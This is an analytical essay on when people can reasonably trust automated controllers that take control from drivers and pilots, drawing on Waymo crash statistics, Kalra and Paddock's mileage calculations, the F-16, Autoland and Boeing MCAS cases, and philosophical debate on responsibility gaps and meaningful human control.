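Moral reasoning changes what people can rely on a controller to do. A driver can rely on ordinary lane-keeping to correct the car's course when its wheels cross a line. If an ethics-aware controller worked well and had readable rules, she could also rely on it to give her own choices a known weight against the danger. This would be an advantage, but Narayanan's controller doesn't offer it because it has no measure of her autonomy.

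Describing machines in moral terms also creates a new risk of overtrust. Dignum observes that people increasingly expect intelligent machines to act as partners with the duties of a human teammate. A driver who hears that her car "respects" her may assume that it understands her situation, when it only has a number for lane position. Hobbs and Li argue that attributing ethical behaviour to AI creates unrealistic expectations. They think designing an ethical AI may be practically impossible, but designing one for ethical use is quite possible.

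### Four conditions for reasonable trust

The accounts define trust differently, but together they suggest what would make it reasonable. Calibrating trust requires evidence that the controller is competent in the conditions where people will use it. Because competence varies with those conditions, the controller must also recognise when it has reached its limits. Baier and Hardin both require the trusted party to take account of a person's interests, and for a controller this means weighing them acceptably against everyone else's. People cannot see these qualities by looking at a car, so independent parties must be able to check for them. Accountability may be a further condition, but it raises separate questions about what happens after a failure.

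Each condition can fail while the other three hold. A lane-keeping controller could weigh interests fairly, have published code and test results, and switch itself off with a warning whenever snow hides the lane markings, but still lack competence on snowy roads. A driver in southern Spain might reasonably trust it to keep her in her lane if she drifts, but a driver in northern Finland would have little reason to do so in January, because it cannot do the job on her roads. Ryan gives the human parallel of a friend who sincerely promises to climb Everest but isn't physically capable of it.

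A controller can also work well in all weathers, detect its own faults and be open to inspection, but weigh people's interests unacceptably. Suppose it counts its passenger's life as worth ten pedestrians' lives. If a swerve would lower the passenger's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and raise a pedestrian's by 5 in 1,000, the controller swerves, because the passenger's benefit multiplied by ten is greater than the pedestrian's added risk. Dignum traces such choices to the values that designers put first, and says that hedonism tends to favour the passenger and benevolence the pedestrian. The passenger may be happy with the car, but the pedestrian has good reason not to trust it, and its competence makes things worse for her because it will reliably swerve. A controller can also fail its own driver by giving her choices so little weight that it does more than she entrusted to it, like the babysitter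 with the purple paint.

Recognition of limits matters when something happens that the tests did not cover. Suppose a stone damages a distance sensor, which then keeps reporting its last reading. A controller that was competent and fair in every test will act on this reading as if it were new, unless its software can detect the fault. The F-16's ground-collision system includes hardware and software checks to make sure its requests to manoeuvre are safe. Narayanan's controller has no comparable safeguard against gaps in its rules, because it produces a middling score when no rule applies.

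Recognising a limit helps only if the machine can then do something safe. Webb and Hunt think a robot that has to choose between watching a building and helping to evacuate a civilian should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate. A car with two seconds to prevent a crash has no time for this, so its designers must decide in advance whether the car should leave the driver in control when it is uncertain.

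If a company builds an excellent controller but keeps its design, tests and incident records secret, openness is the only condition it fails to meet. The controller deserves trust, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from a poor one with good advertising. Years of safe use can partly make up for the secrecy, but emergencies are so rare that drivers will learn little from their own experience about how the controller handles them. Openness helps people find out whether they should trust a controller, while the other conditions make the controller itself better.

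### Passengers, pedestrians, operators and regulators

Whether trust is reasonable also depends on who is trusting. A passenger can decline a ride if she wants more evidence, but she will rarely study a safety case. *Trust in technology* argues that lay people can have rationally justified trust by relying on experts. A passenger could therefore reasonably trust a taxi on the word of an independent inspector, without understanding its software, if she has reason to trust the inspector.

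A pedestrian has no such choice. Ryan notes that people who never delegate anything to AI are still vulnerable to it. If trust means *accepting* vulnerability, as it does for Baier, a pedestrian may not trust the approaching car. She has to cross the road somewhere, and she usually can't tell which controller the car has. The important question for her is whether the people who put the car on the road were justified in exposing her to it. Acceptable weighing and independent checking are especially important to her because she can't protect herself by choosing a different car.

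An operator who can intervene, such as a driver or pilot, needs less confidence in the machine. Webb and Hunt suggest that when trust falls short of what a situation requires, a team can lower the requirement by giving the human more control. A driver, for example, can cancel a mistaken lane correction. But this protection depends on her attention. Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who could have taken manual control but trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed the aircraft. An operator who has fainted cannot intervene, so she needs to have judged the system properly beforehand.

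A regulator could reasonably refuse to approve a controller that a well-informed buyer could reasonably trust, because the regulator decides for other people and sees the effects of small errors across a whole country. Suppose a system for stopping impaired drivers wrongly stops a sober driver in 1 of every 10,000 trips. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year might well accept one such stop a decade, but the regulator would be approving about 23 million of them a year across the United States. The regulator also has to consider people who gain nothing from the system.

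### What people trust in practice

Widespread trust in a controller is weak evidence that it deserves trust, because people respond to many things unrelated to how well it works. In studies that Lee and See review, software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant people, while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Hobbs and Li cite research in which a picture of a human expert on an automated aid's display could sway users, though older adults were less susceptible. They also cite a finding that Mexican citizens are more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids. An aid's accuracy does not depend on its user's nationality, so at least one of these groups probably trusts such aids too much or too little.

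What people hear about a machine beforehand can also affect their trust in it. According to Webb and Hunt, an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found that what people were told about a chatbot could shape how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they thought it was. Webb and Hunt recommend preparing rescue teams similarly, by training them on how their robots make decisions and where they may fail. Learning where a robot fails should improve calibration, whereas a reassuring description could raise trust just as effectively while making calibration worse.

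People who are inclined to trust machines do not necessarily overtrust them. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's tendency to be complacent about automation and counted how many of its failures they noticed. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say that this needs more research. The participants were monitoring a machine, whereas in a takeover the machine monitors the person, so the experiment cannot show how well drivers would notice a mistaken correction.

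Distrust can also do harm. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, point out that drivers who distrust an automated car will keep control even when the automation would drive more safely. Hobbs and Li report that people generally assume at first that automation is perfect and quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. Losing some trust can be reasonable, because one early mistake can be strong evidence that a system is less reliable. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that her car makes a needless correction once in 100 trips or once in 1,000. If it makes exactly one in her first 100 trips, the probability that she has the worse system rises from 50% to about 80%. She is right to trust it less, but she shouldn't necessarily switch it off, because even the worse system may prevent enough crashes to be worth the annoyance.

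Practice can help people judge how far to trust a controller. Hobbs and Li recount how an amateur using three fairly weak laptops won a 2005 chess tournament for teams of humans and computers. He was more willing than stronger players to trust his programs, but he had also trained with them and learned their weaknesses. A driver can learn about lane corrections this way because they happen often, but she may not experience an emergency takeover until she needs one, so for that she depends on training or other people's tests.

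Use is not a reliable measure of trust either. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skills can all make people's reliance on a system differ from their trust in it. The King Air pilots left Autoland on in a difficult emergency, perhaps more because their alternatives were poor than because they trusted the system. Surveys can also mismeasure trust because people may interpret the questions differently, as Webb and Hunt acknowledge. A carmaker could therefore report that most drivers leave its controller on and say they trust it, without showing that it meets any of the four conditions.

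## The safety record of systems that take control

A crash record might show that a controller is competent, which surveys cannot do, but deaths are rare compared with the distance people drive. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles. A machine with twice that death rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of driving its first 50 million miles without killing anyone.

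### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. If a car causes *r* deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is approximately e^(−*rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the car is no deadlier than a human driver, set *r* to the human death rate and find the distance at which this chance falls to 1 − *C*:

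*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.00. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *n* is 3.00 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have a 5% chance of going that far without a death.

The 2025 rate of 1.10 gives about 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But half-year rates are not comparable with annual ones, because fewer people die per mile early in the year. In 2014, for example, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts the rate at 0.99 in the first quarter and 1.17 in the last.

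The formula assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the distance needed at the 2025 rate rises to about 431 million miles, and with two it rises to about 572 million. A clean record also shows only that the car is no worse than a human. Showing that it is better by a particular amount takes much longer, as Kalra and Paddock's results make clear:

| What the record has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
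|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than a human, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The car is 20% better than a human | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Assessing injury rates takes far fewer miles than assessing death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common.

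Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. If they are right, much of the best evidence about a controller will come only after it has begun to put passengers and pedestrians at risk.

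### Waymo's driverless taxis

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, the leading operator of paid driverless taxis in the United States. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculated all of the following figures itself, using crash reports that it must file with NHTSA:

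| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These rates count crashes regardless of who was at fault. They amount to about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected.

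The distance driven exceeds the 161 million miles needed to detect a 20% improvement in injuries, and the reported improvement is four times as large. The result has also been stable, as an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes.

The formula requires 272 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven almost that far, but at least one fatal crash has involved one of its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo was not to blame, but leaving the crash out would make the comparison unfair unless researchers also left blameless drivers out of the human death rate. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes motorcycles, lorries and rural roads.

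### How fair the comparison is

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same cities and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It then weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Without this weighting, taxis that worked mainly on busy central streets would look less safe than they are.

Waymo also adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. On 24 September 2026, Waymo said that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people. Without the adjustment, that number would be about 510. To reach 841, Waymo also assumes that people would otherwise have travelled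 the same distance in human-driven cars, although some might have taken a bus.

The adjustment is reasonable, though, because Waymo has to report even minor crashes and human drivers often don't report them. The airbag comparison gives the same 82% without that adjustment, so the adjustment cannot explain most of the difference.

The percentages also depend on the city. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of that gap comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

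The serious-injury figure is the least reliable because it depends on so few crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would double and the advantage would fall from 95% to about 90%, which would still be a large improvement.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, points out that a crash type's share of the total shrinks if its rate falls by more than the total rate does. Rear-end crashes make up a larger share because their rate falls by less. They account for about 17% of the injury crashes in the human benchmark and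 48% of Waymo's, even though Waymo has about half as many of them. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that driverless cars had made rear-end crashes more common.

Insurance claims offer a partial check on the police data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 86% and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. The second comparison is fairer, since someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a new car would get the benefit of driver assistance either way.

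The insurance study is not fully independent. Quartz (2026) describes it as a collaboration with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, and it covers less than a tenth of Waymo's current mileage. Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Neither criticism gives much reason to doubt that the taxis injure fewer people on the streets they use. But the limit to mapped city roads is a strong reason not to extend the result to snowy country roads or to another company's cars.

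### Failures that crash rates miss

Several of Waymo's failures in 2026 would hardly appear in these figures. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and driverless cars have obstructed emergency crews.

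A driverless taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child puts children at risk but adds nothing to the crash injury count. If a driverless car delays an ambulance, that count also leaves out any harm to the patient. Some of the construction-zone failures happened on freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes. Ordinary drivers seldom make these mistakes, so a machine can have a much better average record than people and still fail at something they find easy.

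NHTSA wants rules that deal with this kind of behaviour. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency would seek public comment on a list of "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and on tests to measure them. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The agency is also removing requirements written for human drivers, and in June it proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in driverless vehicles. A bill before Congress would require manufacturers to submit safety cases, according to the National Law Review.

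In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known the system could not handle.

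Tests like these can expose a bad system before it reaches the public, which a crash record cannot do. They are less useful for distinguishing a good system from a very good one, because a car could pass all 14 tests and still be unprepared for a situation they don't cover. Regulators therefore need both test results and crash records.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about takeover, because its taxis have no driver to overrule. The closest equivalent in everyday driving is automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver doesn't. Potter cites NHTSA's estimate that its standard for such brakes on new cars would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully in force, though the agency has just given carmakers two more years to comply. Because the estimate is a forecast, it doesn't show how many lives the brakes have saved.

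### Three aircraft systems

Aviation has a longer history of machines taking control from people who are operating them. Three systems differ greatly in when they act, how much they can do and how pilots can stop them:

| | F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Garmin Autoland | Boeing's MCAS, original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted path hits the ground and the pilot has not acted | A button, loss of cabin pressure or signs that the pilot is incapacitated | A high reading from one sensor |
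| Authority | A roll to level wings and a hard climb, lasting seconds | Full control until the aircraft has landed and stopped | Repeated nose-down movements, each lasting up to about ten seconds |
| How pilots override it | A switch on the control stick | The autopilot disconnect button | Trim switches stop it briefly; cutout switches disable it |
| Outcome | Credited with saving 13 pilots by 2023 | One safe emergency landing in December 2025 | Two crashes, 346 deaths |

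The F-16 system has the clearest record of saving lives. Hobbs and Li report that it entered service in 2014, after more than three decades of research, and had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023. Nobody can be certain what would have happened without it, but the evidence for these saves is unusually good because the system acts so late that the aircraft was probably about to crash. The tally does not include needless manoeuvres, so it cannot show how often the system interfered with a pilot who had the situation under control.

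Autoland's landing near Denver is harder to interpret. The King Air had lost cabin pressure, and pilots without oxygen can lose consciousness quickly, so there was good reason to act. But the radio message about an incapacitated pilot was wrong, and early news coverage repeated the error. The landing proved that Autoland can bring an aircraft down safely in a real emergency with ice and cloud around, but the pilots might have landed safely themselves, so it is unclear whether the system saved anyone.

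Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, the software adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

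In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control wheel. Each time, MCAS activated again five seconds after he released the switches, because the sensor reading was still false. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

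The pilots could have disabled MCAS with a pair of cutout switches. A different crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before, after another pilot in the cockpit suggested it, and landed safely. But the switches also cut power to the electric trim, so pilots then had to adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew used the switches but could not turn the wheel against the force of the air at high speed. After someone switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

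### What separated the successes from the failure

Safety depends more on whether a system can detect that its information is wrong, and on what it does when a pilot objects, than on how much authority it has. Autoland chooses the airport, flies the whole approach and lands, which is more authority than MCAS had, so authority does not explain the difference in their safety records.

MCAS acted on one sensor's readings without checking them against the other's. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and a fleet makes a million flights a year. A system that relies on one sensor would act wrongly about ten times a year. If it acted only when both sensors agreed, and they failed independently, it would act wrongly about once in 10,000 years. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real sensors can fail together, for instance when they ice over. Hobbs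 and Li note that most aircraft carry three or four copies of important components so that the working ones can outvote a faulty one. They add that extra copies may not help much with AI, which can fail in less familiar ways.

MCAS also resumed after each correction by the pilot. When a pilot reverses the same movement 20 times, that is strong evidence that the machine is wrong, but the software could not use it. Autoland, by contrast, returns control when the pilot presses its disconnect button, and the F-16 system returns control once the path is safe. A car would repeat Boeing's mistake if it kept steering a driver back into her lane however often she steered out.

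Pilots can override a system quickly only if they know what it is doing. Hobbs and Li list an "understandable response" among the F-16 system's design principles, and its roll and climb are easy to recognise. Autoland signals its activation with screens and spoken messages. The Lion Air pilots had a working override but no clear reason to choose it, because they saw several warnings at once and none named MCAS.

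The balance between benefit and harm also differed greatly. When it acts correctly, the F-16 system saves a pilot who is seconds from death, whereas MCAS only made the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. A wrong movement by MCAS could kill everyone aboard. A system should need better evidence before it acts when the benefit is so small and the possible harm so great.

Three systems are too few to show which of these features matters most, and one of them has landed only one aircraft in an emergency. But Boeing's repairs support the diagnosis. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column. US regulators allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020.

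Flight tests alone were unlikely to prove MCAS safe. Hobbs and Li put the reliability requirement for civil aircraft electronics at around one catastrophic failure in a billion, which engineers usually measure in flight hours. The exposure formula implies that demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 800 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day. Engineers therefore rely on analysis of how each part could fail, and that analysis depends on its assumptions. For MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken activation and correct it within seconds.

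### Moral conflicts and ethics components

None of these records shows how a machine would behave in a serious moral conflict, such as a choice between hitting a cyclist and endangering a passenger. Nobody knows how often such conflicts occur. If they arose once in a billion miles, there would be about a 76% chance that Waymo's taxis had not met a single one. Crash reports might not identify one even if it happened, because a report that a car hit a cyclist may not establish whether the car could have safely hit a wall instead.

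The records also cannot show whether an ethics component would improve outcomes, and a small improvement would take a long time to detect on the road. If the component reduced Waymo's injury crashes by 5%, from 0.67 to about 0.64 per million miles, detecting the change by Kalra and Paddock's method would take about 3.5 billion miles. That is 13 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Detecting a 20% reduction would take only about 185 million miles, but a component that mattered only in rare conflicts would probably reduce crashes by much less than 5%.

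A car that stopped needlessly overriding competent drivers would treat them better even if just as many people were hurt, so injury counts would not measure the full benefit.

A cheaper method would be to run the ethics component on an existing fleet without connecting it to the controls. If its output conflicted with the car's action once every 10,000 miles, a distance like Waymo's would produce about 27,000 cases for drivers, pedestrians and ethicists to judge. Their judgements would show which decisions people consider better, but not which would have hurt fewer people.

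## Who is answerable when no human was in control

However good a fleet's record is, one of its cars will eventually kill someone, and the victim's family will want to know who is answerable. For example, a driverless taxi might approach a man carrying a tall mirror across a road at dusk. Its cameras pick up a reflection of empty tarmac. Its software has learned from millions of miles of driving to ignore reflections in puddles and shop windows, so the car does not brake, and it kills him. The company had tested the car with prams, umbrellas and wheelchairs, but nobody had thought to test it with mirrors.

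Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for such a death. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine's actions, or enough foresight of them.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.

If all three are true, the death falls into a responsibility gap.

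### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

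A learning machine upsets this division, because no manual can describe what it will do after it has changed itself. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which ground was easy to cross and uses those records to choose its route. If the rover drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator on Earth, and the programmer can reply that the choice depended on what the rover recorded on Mars.

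A learning machine's mistakes are not always defects. An office lift that learns by trial and error must sometimes try something that works badly, and may leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it must find a way to deal with harms for which no one can justly be blamed.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft whose artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the more the decision is the machine's own, the less anyone else is responsible for it. He adds that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it, in a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017). Blaming the officer who ordered the weapon's use would sometimes mean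 blaming him for actions he did not control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because he believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it.

He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. A driverless car could therefore pass his test if deaths like the one in the mirror case were rare. But one of his reasons for objecting is that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. The family of a man killed on the road while carrying a mirror has at least as strong a claim to know this.

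### Testing the premises on the mirror case

Whether the company had enough foresight depends on what it needed to foresee. Nobody foresaw the mirror, but the company could foresee that its cars would meet objects it had not tested them on. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone even though she could not have known whom she would hit.

Suppose the company estimates that unforeseen situations will cause one death every 200 million miles. Over 400 million miles it should expect two such deaths, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they do not rule out any particular error. Although such statistics don't show that anyone should have thought of mirrors, they do show that the particular people who decided to launch the cars accepted some deaths in doing so. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*,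 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a car on the road when she knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

The company can be responsible for the launch without deserving blame for it. At the 2025 US rate, about 4.4 people die for every 400 million miles of driving. If the two unforeseen deaths were the only ones the cars caused, the launch was probably justified. The company would still have something to explain, even though it may have done nothing wrong.

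The premise that no human was in control fits a machine that keeps learning after its release better than a car whose software the company fixed and tested beforehand. The company chose the car's training data, tests, streets and operating hours, so people did have control, but that control was divided among many of them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. One engineer may have selected the training footage, another the test objects, and a manager the launch date, and each may have done their job reasonably well. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, large organisations had this problem long before artificial intelligence. Learning software makes it worse because how it works is hard to understand.

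The claim that the machine cannot bear responsibility is the strongest of the three, at least for today's cars. But Sparrow's argument is weaker for these cars because they are so simple. In his account, other people lose responsibility when a machine acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen, and a driverless taxi has not chosen its ends. He says that a weapon which merely operates without immediate human control raises no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. An ethics-aware controller has not chosen its ends either, because its moral rules come from its designers.

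So the argument leaves open the possibility that nobody deserves blame for the mirror death, but it does not show that nobody has anything to answer for. If an engineer had warned that the cameras missed reflective objects and a manager had ignored her, someone would also be to blame.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four, because people mean different things by "responsibility". The mirror case could involve any of them:

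| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the mirror case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | The engineers cannot tell the family why the car kept going |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The regulator approved the car using data it could not examine |
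| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Each team assumed that another was looking for unusual objects |

A culpability gap is possible but probably uncommon, because it requires everyone involved to have a valid excuse. Investigations of serious accidents often find that somebody ignored a warning or skipped a test.

Gaps in moral accountability are easier to find. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient because she doesn't understand the software that produced it. The taxi company's engineers could be in a similar position, although they could still explain why they thought the car was ready.

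The public version of this problem arises when officials depend on private companies for information. Some US states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the software's mistakes. A road regulator that relies on a manufacturer's confidential test results faces the same danger.

The gap in active responsibility seems the most plausible, and it can exist before anyone is hurt. An engineer may believe safety is another department's job, or she may know it is hers but be unable to resist pressure to launch. The first engineer needs to learn her duties, while the second needs the power to delay the launch.

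Better technology or new compensation rules would close only some of these gaps. If engineers work out after the crash how the mirror caused the car's error, they can give the family an explanation, but that explanation does not show that anyone could have predicted the crash. Compensation helps the family but does not explain the crash, and a rich company may find it cheaper to pay than to change.

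### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no special responsibility gap, because responsibility takes several forms and people can still demand answers and improvements when one form is unavailable. Peter Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to explain when they arise and why they would be so bad. His challenge is somewhat persuasive in the mirror case. If the family receives compensation and a full explanation, and the company fixes the fault, the only thing missing is someone to blame, and blaming someone would be unfair if nobody did wrong.

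Others doubt that the debate about responsibility gaps is new or well framed. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect it to older disputes about how much reactions such as resentment and gratitude matter to responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

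Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame for a harm, but they compare these cases to bridge collapses. Bridges sometimes fall even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care for software that learns. If engineers alone set the standard, they could honestly conclude that they had met it while the public disagreed. For much the same reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence.

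### Taking responsibility without fault

A person can also take responsibility for a harm that was not her fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but most people would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. In the same way, the head of the taxi company could meet the dead man's family, explain what happened, apologise and make sure the cars can detect mirrors.

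Volunteering to take responsibility could close the gap in moral accountability, but it would not make the volunteer culpable, since accepting blame does not make someone deserve it. It also works only if the volunteer has real power. If a company named a junior employee as the person responsible for its cars, a victim's family would learn little from someone who had no say in the launch.

### Could some gaps be welcome?

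Danaher has argued in later work that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious wrong. If a car must hit either a child in the road or an adult on the pavement, a human driver might carry the guilt for life whichever she chose. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that guilt.

But someone still has to write the machine's rules. Narayanan wrote a rule that makes his adapted controller favour swerving when the pedestrian ahead is young. A designer who writes such a rule at her desk may suffer less than a driver who has a second to decide, but her rule could determine what thousands of cars do. In the mirror case, the car could have braked without sacrificing anyone, so there was no tragic choice to make. Danaher's argument therefore helps little with ordinary crashes, where a machine simply makes a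 mistake.

### Keeping a responsible person in the system

Another approach is to design systems so that someone is always responsible. Meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, is meant to do this through two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it rises and falls as the temperature does, and a change in humidity alone makes no difference. A car tracks pedestrians' safety if it drives more cautiously when the danger to them increases.

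Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can and cannot do and know that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. In the mirror case, an engineer might have known that the cameras could miss reflective objects, while the executive who approved the launch did not. If the engineer had no say in the launch, neither would meet the condition.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that an unsupervised car could be under meaningful human control if, for example, it ran in a lane of its own with signs it could read. The machine need not contain explicit moral values, as long as the people and organisations around it make the whole system respond to the right reasons.

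To make the two conditions more useful to engineers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties. A car that can take control from its driver might satisfy them as follows:

| Property | What the car would need |
|---|---|
| A defined moral domain | Limits on when it may take control, based on values such as safety and personal freedom as well as road conditions |
| Compatible understanding | A driver and a car with matching models of who is in control and what each can do |
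| Ability and authority that match responsibility | No one who must answer for something she lacked the power or skill to control |
| Links between machine actions and human decisions | Records connecting each takeover to the people who set its conditions and who knew they were responsible |

The researchers, from engineering, philosophy and design, developed these properties through discussion and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. They have not shown that the properties prevent responsibility gaps in a working system. They consider all four necessary but not sufficient, and note that people could still use a system under meaningful human control for bad ends.

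### Can a controller overrule its user and meet these conditions?

One of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' requirements is that people have a reasonable way of overruling the machine. Yet they also cite, as a useful model, the flight envelope protection that prevents pilots from giving commands that would take an aircraft beyond its operating limits. The two ideas are compatible if the person who can overrule the machine need not be the one at the controls. A car that stopped drunk drivers would be pointless if they could all cancel the stop, but a remote operator could be given that power instead.

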